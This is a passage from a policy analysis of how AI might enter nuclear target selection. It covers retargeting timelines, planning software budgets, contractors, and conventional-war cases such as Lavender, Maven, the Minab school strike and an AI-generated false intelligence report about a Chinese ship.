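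Much of this is inference. The authors say that large parts of the real system are classified and that they "connected the dots" using open sources. For example, they expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, though they acknowledge that the manufacturer does not mention it. Some of their other evidence comes from conventional warfare, such as a study of Ukraine they cite on reassessment after a strike. The primer is a sensible outline, because any system for changing targets quickly would need something like these six parts, but it does not establish that Strategic Command has built a system that works this way.

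### A launcher that moves

Suppose planners have prepared an option whose targets include a mobile missile launcher at a known site. During a crisis, the launcher drives to a new site and stays there for 60 minutes. Under the prepared option, a weapon is still aimed at the old site, which is now empty.

First, a satellite, aircraft or other sensor must detect a vehicle at the new site. Analysts must then confirm that it is a launcher and not a decoy or an ordinary truck. They also need to know whether it is the launcher from the old site, because if that one has not moved, there are now two targets.

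Next, planners choose a new aimpoint and a weapon that can reach it. They check the weapon's timing against that of other weapons and estimate the likely harm to civilians. If they take the weapon from another target, they may have to find a replacement weapon for that target.

The president would then have to authorize the changed option before any order to attack. It is unclear from public sources whether officers could replace one target with another within an option that the president had already ordered.

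Finally, the crew needs a valid order and the new target data. Getting these to a submerged submarine is harder because the Navy's very-low-frequency broadcasts go only one way, so the crew cannot use them to confirm that the message arrived.

The table shows how the minutes might add up, starting when the launcher reaches its new site. The two flight times are rough figures for missiles fired at the United States from Russia and from a nearby submarine. All the other numbers are invented.

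| Step | Slow calculation (minutes) | Fast calculation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 | 10 |
| Confirm | 10 | 10 |
| Recalculate | 15 | 1 |
| Approve | 10 | 10 |
| Send the order and fire | 5 | 5 |
| **Time of launch** | **50** | **36** |
| Arrival after a 30-minute flight | 80 | 66 |
| Arrival after a 15-minute flight | 65 | 51 |

The launcher leaves after 60 minutes, so the weapon arrives in time only if the calculation is fast and the flight is short. With the longer flight, the weapon arrives too late even if the calculation takes 14 minutes less. Saving that time would then help only if the launcher stayed for 66 to 80 minutes.

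A commander who wanted to use the longer-range missile would have to save time somewhere else. Cutting confirmation and approval from ten minutes to one minute each would save another 18 minutes, and the weapon would arrive after 48 minutes. But people use these steps to check whether the target is real and decide whether to attack it. Once software has made the calculation nearly instant, any remaining pressure to save time is pressure to shorten human review. This is probably the best argument for treating adaptive targeting more strictly than peacetime planning, and it applies even if the software never makes a mistake.

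Even if a strike is calculated perfectly, its target may have moved by the time the weapon lands. Suppose a mobile launcher drives away at 30 kilometers an hour just as the missile aimed at it takes off. After 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometers, an area of about 700 square kilometers. If one weapon could destroy a launcher within 3 kilometers, it would cover about 28 square kilometers, so at least 25 weapons would be needed to cover the whole area. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, perhaps by a lot. But a ballistic missile cannot follow the launcher, and although a bomber can receive a new location on the way, it might take hours to get there.

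Planners can account for the possibility that a target will move when they estimate an attack's chance of success. If damage expectancy is 0.6 for a launcher that stays put, and there is an even chance that it will leave, the overall damage expectancy is 0.3. Planners might reasonably decide to use the weapon on a fixed target instead.

### What the 2025 exercise found

The Institute for Security and Technology wrote *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* as a primer for a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025, where more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed AI in NC3. The primer describes four imaginary worlds with different levels of AI use and regulation. It has two questions on adaptive targeting: how AI-driven targeting affects the stability of deterrence, and what safeguards or laws exist to prevent miscalculation.

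The Institute for Security and Technology does not appear to have published the participants' answers to either question. Its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports three general lessons from the workshop: stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions; researchers need war games that test decision-support tools under pressure; and no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of military AI, let alone AI in NC3. The third is relevant to a ban on AI in targeting, but none of them is a conclusion about adaptive targeting.

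The Institute's staff wrote the exercise's imaginary worlds to start a discussion, and the Institute warns that they "should not be viewed as fact". In one, states have prohibited AI from "autonomously altering or recommending target lists", which sounds much like Kimball's proposal. In another, AI updates nuclear target lists in real time and makes war more likely. These stories are not evidence that the participants supported a ban or expected AI to take over targeting.

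Sylvia Mishra, who helped run the project, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) that the team chose to focus on adaptive targeting, strategic warning and decision support because it expected AI use and risk to be greatest in these areas. That was a starting assumption, and the primer itself ranks targeting as a secondary use of AI, behind strategic warning and decision support.

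Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, says in the Institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) that NC3 operators are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrust the tools and doubt the quality of the data. He still expects AI to "seep into" planning and the development of courses of action over time. If he is right on both points, AI could enter target planning through small software upgrades, without anyone clearly deciding to use it there.

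### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is public about how other countries change their nuclear plans. Kristensen reported in 1998 that NATO had also adopted adaptive planning. This matters for the European members that host American bombs and for Britain, whose submarines have a role in NATO's nuclear strategy. He did not say how long it took to change a NATO plan.

Saltini and colleagues describe the command systems of four other states. Russia, like the United States, has a large, old system that links hundreds of sites, vehicles and satellites. China's is simpler and has less old equipment, so China can add new technology faster. In India, a political council led by the prime minister heads the nuclear command authority. The prime minister also leads Pakistan's equivalent, but a military planning division runs nuclear affairs in practice.

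None of this shows how planners in those countries choose a new target or how long they take. China may find it easier to install new software, but that does not mean it wants to revise targets during a war or that its leaders want a long list of options. Targeting a launcher that has moved would involve the same basic steps anywhere, since every state has to find the launcher before it can aim at it. But who approves the change, and how much time they have, could be very different from one state to another.

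## Where AI could enter nuclear target selection

Software has helped select nuclear targets for decades, but whether that software includes AI depends on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, which is true if "AI" covers any program that automates part of a judgment. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls existing early-warning systems "semi-automated" and treats AI mainly as a possible improvement to them. When judging a ban, it is more useful to ask how much of a program's work a reviewer can check than whether the program counts as AI. The answer depends on the type of software.

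### What a reviewer can check

Older planning software follows rules that people wrote. One rule might flag every aimpoint within ten kilometers of a city. A reviewer can read the rule, disagree with it and trace each flag back to it.

The programs that allocate weapons also work from written instructions. Planners enter the target values, the available weapons and the limits, and the program, called a solver, searches for the assignment with the highest score. The search may have too many steps for anyone to follow, but a reviewer can confirm that the answer respects the limits, recompute the score, and change one value to see what difference it makes.

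In machine learning, engineers give a program thousands of labeled examples, such as photographs of missile launchers and ordinary trucks, and the program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its own labels mostly match the ones it was given. Nobody writes a rule for telling launchers from trucks, and a targeting officer could not read one in those numbers. A reviewer can examine the training examples, the results of tests on new examples, and the photograph behind any particular label. The tests are informative only if real cases resemble the test cases, and an opponent who hides launchers will try to make them look different from those in the tests.

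According to a 2025 analysis on the website The Republic of Agora, it is becoming possible to prove, for some classes of AI problem, that a system will never fail in normal conditions. This probably helps more with flight control than with target selection, because engineers can specify a safe flight path, but nobody can specify in advance what every hidden missile store will look like.

Language models generate text, code or plans in response to a written request. A reviewer can read the request, the documents that came with it and the answer, and check each statement against its source. A model can also generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer.

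An agent is usually a language model connected to other software, which lets it carry out a series of steps such as searching a database, running a solver and writing up the result. It can keep a log of each step, but the log may be very long and won't include information about records the agent never opened.

A planning system could combine all of these. For example, a solver might take its target values from a learned ranking, and a reviewer who checked only the solver would miss any errors in the ranking.

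### From satellite images to target files

AI could help with at least eight steps in target planning. The table lists possible uses. For most, there is no public evidence that any nuclear planner has adopted them.

| Step | Input | Output | What a reviewer would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find objects in imagery | Satellite and aircraft images | Labeled objects | A photograph with a box and a label |
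| Merge intelligence | Labels, intercepted signals, written reports | One assessment of each site | A map symbol and a probability |
| Write target files | The assessment and its sources | A description of the site | A few pages of text with citations |
| Rank targets | Target files and guidance | An ordered list | The top of the list |
| Allocate weapons | Target values, weapons, limits | Weapons matched to aimpoints | The assignments and a total score |
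| Estimate civilian harm | Aimpoints, yields, weather, population | Expected deaths and injuries | A number, perhaps with a range |
| Draft options | Assignments and guidance | Attack options with summaries | A title, a short text and some totals |
| Revise options in a war | Damage reports, new locations, remaining weapons | Changed options | A list of proposed changes |

A mistake could pass from one step to the next. Suppose image software labels a fertilizer warehouse as a missile store.

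Image analysis is an obvious use for AI because there are far more images than analysts can study. Suppose a region has 10,000 large buildings, 20 of which store missiles. Software that catches 95 percent of the real stores and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings will flag 19 real stores and about 100 others. Analysts then have about 119 buildings to check instead of 10,000. But about five in six of the flags are wrong, and analysts have no particular reason to look for the one store the software missed. An analyst checking a wrongly flagged warehouse might also find the photograph ambiguous and pass it on as a possible missile store.

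Software could then merge the image with other intelligence. Suppose the odds that a site is a missile store start out even, and each of two reports, taken alone, would multiply them by four. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should rise only to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An analyst who sees "94 percent" cannot tell which case applies unless the software also records where each report came from.

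A language model could use the merged assessment to write the target file, which describes what the site is, where it is, how hard it is to destroy and what surrounds it. A summary can easily omit a word like "probable", and once the file lists the warehouse as a missile store, everyone who uses the file starts from that claim. Even a careful reviewer who follows the citations will find only the merged assessment and the same ambiguous photograph behind it.

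All of this could happen before the nuclear planners are involved. In the United States, planners start from an intelligence database, so a mistake in it can reach them even if they use no AI. Other military commands can also introduce mistakes. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that Strategic Command and other commands "nominate, vet and select" targets. A regional command that already finds conventional targets with an AI system such as Maven could nominate one of those targets for the nuclear plan. A ban on AI in Strategic Command's planning software alone would not prevent this.

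### From target files to attack options

Software needs some measure of importance to rank the targets. People could write that measure themselves, or engineers could train a program on planners' past choices. Training would be convenient, since the guidance has not given target categories numerical values, but the program would then reproduce old priorities even after a president had changed them. If the Pentagon does put less emphasis on damage limitation, a program trained on earlier plans might keep ranking missile stores, and the warehouse with them, near the top.

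Weapon allocation needs new technology less, since ordinary solvers can already do it. Machine learning could supply some of the inputs, such as the chance of getting through air defenses, or find a good answer faster. Wrong inputs can still lead to a worse plan. In the earlier example with four weapons and three targets, the best plan had an expected total of 15 points. If target C is the warehouse, valued at 5 points because someone believed it held missiles, but is actually worth nothing, that plan is worth 12 points. Without C, the best plan would put two weapons on A and two on B, for 13.4 points.

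A reviewer who recomputed the original score would get 15 again, because the arithmetic is correct. The plan also now includes a nuclear attack on a fertilizer warehouse, which matters more than the lost points.

Estimating civilian harm requires data on the weapon, the weather and the population. Detailed simulations of blast, fire and fallout can be slow, and a machine-learning model trained to approximate them could cover many more weather conditions in the same time. But an error in the estimate can change the target list. In the earlier example, a 4-point penalty for civilian harm took target B out of the plan. If software underestimated the harm by half, the penalty would fall to 2 points and B would go back in. Lawyers reviewing the plan might not catch the error, because they would probably be using the same estimate.

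A language model or an agent could also group the targets into options and write the summaries. It could produce dozens of options in the time a staff needs for one, and someone would then have to choose the few that the president sees. If software made that choice too, it would greatly influence the outcome, even if the president could pick any option on the final list. By this stage the warehouse is probably part of a total, such as "three missile stores", and a president reading the summary has no reason to ask about it.

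### Revising the options during a war

In a war, an agent could repeat most of these steps whenever new information arrived. Officers would see a list of proposed changes and might have only minutes to study it.

Suppose an attack has destroyed the warehouse. The software subtracts the missiles supposedly stored there from its estimate of the opponent's remaining force. The estimate is now too low, and the president may be told that one more attack could destroy the rest. So a wrong label on a photograph can affect whether to attack again, as well as the choice of target.

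In this case the mistake was made in the first few steps. The reviewers could have checked the arithmetic, applied the law properly and followed the guidance without finding it. Only someone who went back to the photograph and questioned it would have found the mistake. That is a reason to doubt that a human check at the end of the process can make up for weak checks at the start.

People make such mistakes without AI and can pass them on to colleagues who trust the file, but an analyst who misreads one building may read the next one correctly. Software that mistakes one design of warehouse for a missile store will tend to do so wherever that design appears, so it can repeat the error on a much larger scale. The resulting target files will be consistent with one another, which may make them look more reliable than they are.

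### What Strategic Command has disclosed

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, raised a similar concern in October 2024. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, he called for research into the "cascading effects of AI models" and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" (Cotton, 2024). He also announced that the command was developing AI-enabled, "human-led decision support tools" for complex situations with little time, but insisted that AI must never make the decisions. He did not mention target selection or explain what the tools would recommend.

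Much of the speech was about more ordinary problems. The command's data came in incompatible formats, staff still entered some of it by hand, and new systems took a long time to be approved for use. Cotton admitted that the command had "a long way to go". A good AI targeting system would have been hard to build on such data, although some parts of the command may have had better data than others.

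The data may improve for reasons unrelated to targeting. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, that many parts of the American nuclear command system used analog technology and are only now becoming digital. AI generally needs digital data in consistent formats, so routine modernization makes it easier to add AI later, whether or not anyone plans to. Hays also quotes Cotton's March 2025 testimony to the Senate that the command needed data scientists with AI expertise to use the technology fully.

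Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has also stressed technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* quotes him as wanting to use "data advantage, for decision advantage". In March 2026 testimony that Kimball quotes, Correll said AI is now "integral" to the command's mission and linked this to a Pentagon initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce.

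Correll may mean that staff across the command now use AI, for anything from summarizing routine reports to merging intelligence about possible targets. His wording is stronger than that of Cotton, who spoke a year earlier of opportunities to move towards AI in nuclear systems. But Correll was describing the command's whole mission, which also includes work outside nuclear planning.

No public source up to early December 2026 appears to show AI selecting a nuclear target. The officials' statements indicate only that Strategic Command uses AI to analyze information and has been developing tools to support decisions. Either could influence target selection, but public evidence doesn't establish whether it does.

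### Budgets for the planning software

The budget for the planning software is a sensible place to look for signs of AI in target selection. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) covers an upgrade to the Mission Planning and Analysis System, the part of the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network that planners use to develop nuclear and conventional attack options. The Air Force requested $24.3 million for fiscal year 2020. It wanted a more resilient system and better analysis of an attack's consequences, and planned to use "proven technologies". The document doesn't mention AI, but it is more than seven years old.

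Consequence analysis is relevant to estimating civilian harm. The National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI), a University of Nebraska center that works for Strategic Command, has helped with this analysis. According to NSRI (2023), its experts explained how the effects of nuclear weapons occur and how they relate to planning. Ordinary physics models can do this analysis without machine learning, so the project is not evidence of AI use.

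An older requirements document from Strategic Command (STRATCOM) lists separate software products for targeting, missiles, aircraft and analysis. If the current software is divided similarly, the command could add AI to one part without changing the others. Officials could then truthfully call the change a small upgrade.

The successor program is the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which merges the existing planning network with other nuclear planning software. The Air Force requested $75.2 million for its development in fiscal year 2026, according to *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a page in HigherGov's database of government spending. The page also lists $6.4 million for procurement. The program combines several older budgets, so the larger sum doesn't show that planning software has become more ambitious.

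According to HigherGov, the system will support consequence analysis, deliberate and adaptive planning, and crisis planning. It therefore covers both jobs from which Kimball wants to exclude AI, and AI for target selection would probably appear there first. The stated purposes neither require AI nor rule it out. A member of Congress could ask the Air Force which of the program's functions use machine learning. That question is much more specific than whether a human remains in the loop.

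### Contractors and AI companies

Some contracts do mention AI. In May 2025 GDIT, the information technology business of General Dynamics, won a $1.5 billion contract for Strategic Command's computer network, with one base year and six optional years. It plans to integrate AI and machine learning into the command's "enterprise data" to help decision-makers (GDIT, 2025). That term could mean personnel records, intelligence or both.

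In February 2026 the command awarded the Nebraska institute a five-year contract worth up to $499 million, which HigherGov lists as covering engineering and research. Cotton said in 2024 that university research centers were helping the command make its data more accessible and make decisions. The contract may pay for some of that work, but its general description is not evidence of AI in targeting.

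The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* found several job advertisements in 2026 that offer a little more detail. General Dynamics wanted an engineer to use AI to simplify command and control at Strategic Command. Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher at the command's headquarters to help integrate AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. DEFCON AI, another contractor, wanted an expert on the command to help model "planning constructs, and operational decision frameworks".

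The DEFCON AI job seems closest to target planning, but it was for modeling and simulation, which the military also uses for training and comparing forces. The New Republic concludes from the advertisements that AI is increasingly part of nuclear command and control. The advertisements are good evidence that contractors expected to do such work, but not that anyone finished it or that it involved choosing targets.

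The magazine also describes Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 percent accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the software predicted, because some predictions are easy, such as that a quiet base will stay quiet. Rhombus also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, which resembles the early steps of finding objects and merging intelligence. The article does not connect the company's predictions to a nuclear target list.

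There is even less public information about the companies that make the most capable general models. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that Anthropic had been shut out of American military contracts after refusing to work on autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI and others were taking over. Saalman lists the use of OpenAI models at the national laboratories among the nuclear-related uses of AI, but the nuclear weapons laboratories design and maintain warheads, which is a different job from choosing targets. No public record appears to connect either company's models to nuclear target selection.

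In December 2024 the Pentagon also announced four pilot projects to test generative AI in 15 kinds of work, including command and control and decision support. Saalman treats these projects as part of a general expansion of military AI. Nuclear planners could later adopt tools from them, but the announcement was not about nuclear planning.

Strategic Command and industry also have representatives on the executive committee of the Institute for Security and Technology's AI and NC3 project. The project gives officials and companies a place to discuss the subject, but it is not a program to build anything.

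Other nuclear uses of AI have little to do with targets. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for its land-based missiles' maintenance data, which was spread across 60 disconnected systems. A ban on AI in all nuclear operations might stop such a project with no obvious gain in human control over targeting, while a ban limited to target selection could allow it.

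### Other nuclear-armed states

Saalman's survey found that the United States publishes far more about AI and nuclear weapons than China or India does. A longer list of known American projects may therefore reflect greater openness rather than greater use.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" that use AI. It also describes efforts to improve early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Saalman infers that AI would help the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, sort through data and pass on information quickly. Drawing largely on technical, media and industry reports, she also links AI to precision guidance in the DF-26 missile and to decision-making in radars and bombers. Guidance helps a missile hit a target that someone has already chosen. Decision-making software in a radar or bomber could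 be closer to target selection, but the term "decision-making" is too vague to tell.

In 2018 researchers at China's Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries don't trust each other. They also reported Chinese and Russian concern that American AI could track mobile missile launchers. Both points are about finding objects, the first step in the table. Neither is a statement of government policy or evidence of what Chinese planners use.

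For Russia, the main recent document is a May 2026 report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the passage Kimball quotes, the government promises that people will keep "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. Russia could keep this promise and still use AI to assist with target selection, but the passage does not show whether it does.

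In a 2022 paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This promise, like Cotton's in 2025, may well cover target selection, but it doesn't rule out AI proposing targets for people to approve. There appears to be no public evidence that British, French or Russian planners use AI to select nuclear targets, and no public assurance that they don't.

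India's government said in 2003 that a cabinet committee had reviewed the "targeting strategy for a retaliatory attack". A 2022 defense ministry report on military AI covers dozens of uses but never uses the word "nuclear". Saalman found that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons with her.

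## What AI-assisted targeting has done in conventional war

Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets for conventional weapons in Gaza and Iran. These wars provide the nearest thing to practical evidence about AI in nuclear target selection, but much of the public information comes from anonymous officials, and the armed forces involved have denied some of it and declined to discuss the rest.

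### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Gospel is the less disputed of the two, because the Israeli military has described it in public. In November 2023 the military wrote on its website that Gospel extracts up-to-date intelligence and produces a recommendation for an analyst. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts have stopped disagreeing with it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that a machine, generally taken to be Gospel, produced 100 a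 day in the 2021 war, and that the military attacked half of them.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The six said engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants and then used it to search for similar patterns in data on most of Gaza's population. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

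One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers also said that the length of the list depended on the score required to count someone as a militant, and that commanders wanted more targets. Commanders decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill, reportedly 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks. People therefore made the most important decisions, but they made them once for thousands of cases and gave each case very little attention.

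The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal rules. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial, but it was about earlier operations and is not evidence of how officers used Lavender after October 2023. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, and others may have taken longer.

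### Maven, from drone video to NATO

The American system, Maven, started in 2017 with a much narrower task. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview that its first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, chose computer vision to demonstrate what AI could do for the military. The software labeled objects in images, and analysts interpreted the labels.

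Palantir's Maven Smart System does far more. Manson told GZERO Media, for *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), that more than 179 data feeds now flow into it. The system combines them for planners and commanders, and it now includes language models such as Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025, American commands around the world were already using it heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

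NATO adopted its own version that month. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The alliance's military headquarters reported the milestone on 30 June, and NATO (2026) announced it in August. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, quotes the American colonel in charge saying the system now has authority to operate "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The system met the headquarters' requirements and gained security accreditation for classified networks. None of this shows how often it misidentifies buildings.

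Few accuracy figures are public. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow, while soldiers identified them correctly 84 percent of the time. The software has very likely improved since then, but the drop in snow is still a useful warning for nuclear planners, because a nuclear war could also produce images unlike anything in the training data.

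### Forty-five seconds for each target

People who write about Maven often repeat that an officer can approve 80 targets an hour with it and only 30 without it. The comparison appears to come from *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson, in which one American targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour. He made that estimate two years before the war with Iran, and Bloomberg did not present it as the result of a controlled test.

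An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the arithmetic is simple:

3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 seconds for each target without Maven

3,600 ÷ 80 = 45 seconds for each target with Maven

The officer saves 75 seconds per target. Whether his judgment suffers depends on how he used to spend that time, which the published figure doesn't show. Suppose he spent 80 of the original 120 seconds opening files and copying coordinates, and 40 seconds thinking about the target. If Maven cuts the clerical work to 5 seconds, he finishes in 45 seconds without losing any thinking time. But if he originally spent 20 seconds on clerical work and 100 seconds thinking, the same 5 seconds of clerical work would leave him only 40 seconds to think if he is to reach 80 targets an hour.

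Forty-five seconds is not enough time to open the underlying images, look for a more recent one and ask an analyst about a discrepancy. It could be enough for a final signature on a well-prepared file, and other people may already have checked the target.

Other published figures on speed measure different things, and some are only goals. The last column of the table shows how much time each figure would leave per target if one person handled every target without a break.

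| Published figure | What it describes | Time per target for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | Output of Israel's system in 2021, according to Kochavi | 14 minutes |
| 30 an hour | One American officer's sign-offs without Maven | 120 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | Targets Maven could process before it had language models, according to Manson | 86 seconds |
| 80 an hour | The same officer's sign-offs with Maven | 45 seconds |
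| 20 seconds each | One Israeli officer's checks of Lavender's names | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 a day | Targets Maven could process with language models, according to Manson | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | An American corps's goal for decisions to choose or dismiss a target | 3.6 seconds |

The goal in the last row belonged to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco described it in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She also reported that about 20 people using Maven could do work comparable to that of a targeting cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. This is less alarming than 3.6 seconds, but a much smaller staff also means far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

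Before it had language models, Maven could reportedly process 1,000 targets a day, the same rate that nuclear planners in the 1990s hoped to reach when retargeting against mobile forces. This proves little about nuclear planning, because processing a target in Maven is a different task from assigning a nuclear weapon to one. But it does suggest that finding and listing targets may no longer be the slowest part of targeting.

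### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. Nuclear planners also select targets and allocate weapons to them.

Claude was part of the system, despite a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, The Decoder reported, citing earlier accounts. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several sources who say that tools including Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Suggested targets were not necessarily attacked, and there appears to be no public count of how many suggestions officers rejected. Without that count, outsiders can't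 tell whether human review made much difference. The American military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

Iran's side may also have used AI. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to compile targeting material on the US Navy. The user had Claude help build software to track naval positions from public information, including ships' transponder identifiers and commercial satellite images. Anthropic did not link the material to any attack.

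### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the compound in quick succession while at least 170 students were there. Counts of the dead, most of whom were children, range from about 165 to 182.

A preliminary American military investigation found that the United States had hit the school through a "targeting error", two officials told The Intercept (2026), although President Trump claimed that Iran had hit it. The error reportedly involved outdated targeting data. Prospect noted that satellite images from 2013 show the school complex was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, so an old record could have been correct when it was written.

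Reporters have since described two failures. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike and wrote a note, but others missed it, and the military's systems did not share information properly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that the military ignored them for "expediency".

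Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the note never reached the people who chose the target, better software might have found it and saved the school. If officers saw a warning and went ahead anyway, another warning would probably have helped little. They would have needed more time, or a rule against approving targets with old intelligence.

It is not publicly known whether AI had any part in selecting the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred the question to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI. That seems the more likely explanation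 on current evidence. Still, AI could have contributed indirectly if it suggested so many targets that people had too little time to check old ones. The report of "expediency" is consistent with this, but nobody has published evidence linking that expediency to AI.

Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike violated the laws of war and could not be dismissed as a blameless mistake. AP (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings.

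### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The article drew on a CNN story from ten days earlier, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US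 to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

There appears to be no official confirmation. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the manifest intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The other articles retell CNN's account without adding independent sources, so they are not further evidence that it happened. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear parts, or it may have misread an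 entry for ordinary industrial equipment, which would be a more understandable mistake.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. Biddle writes that the episode could have led to human extinction, which seems exaggerated. The planned operation was a boarding, the word "nuclear" referred to the supposed cargo, and no account mentions either country's nuclear forces. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, a seizure of its own or something worse, and nobody can say how likely each was.

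The reported sequence still resembles the earlier example of the mislabeled warehouse. A person was involved at every stage. The first one did not catch the error, but people who had enough time to check the original evidence eventually did. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors and said the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

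### Comparing these cases with peacetime nuclear planning

The speed figures don't transfer well to a peacetime nuclear plan. By unofficial estimates, the American plan had at most 3,000 targets in 2001. One officer reviewing them over six months, or about 1,000 working hours, could spend 20 minutes on each. Ten officers dividing the list could spend more than three hours on each. If an officer approved a peacetime nuclear target in 45 seconds, the cause would be poor management rather than the pace of war.

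Minab is relevant to peacetime nuclear planning even though it happened in wartime. The school was a fixed site, and the military apparently had years to correct its records. Nuclear planners also start from a database of installations, many of which stay on the list for a long time. Months of review help only if someone checks whether old entries are still accurate, and people have fewer occasions to check when the list changes slowly. Banning AI would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if the banned software would have compared old entries with new images.

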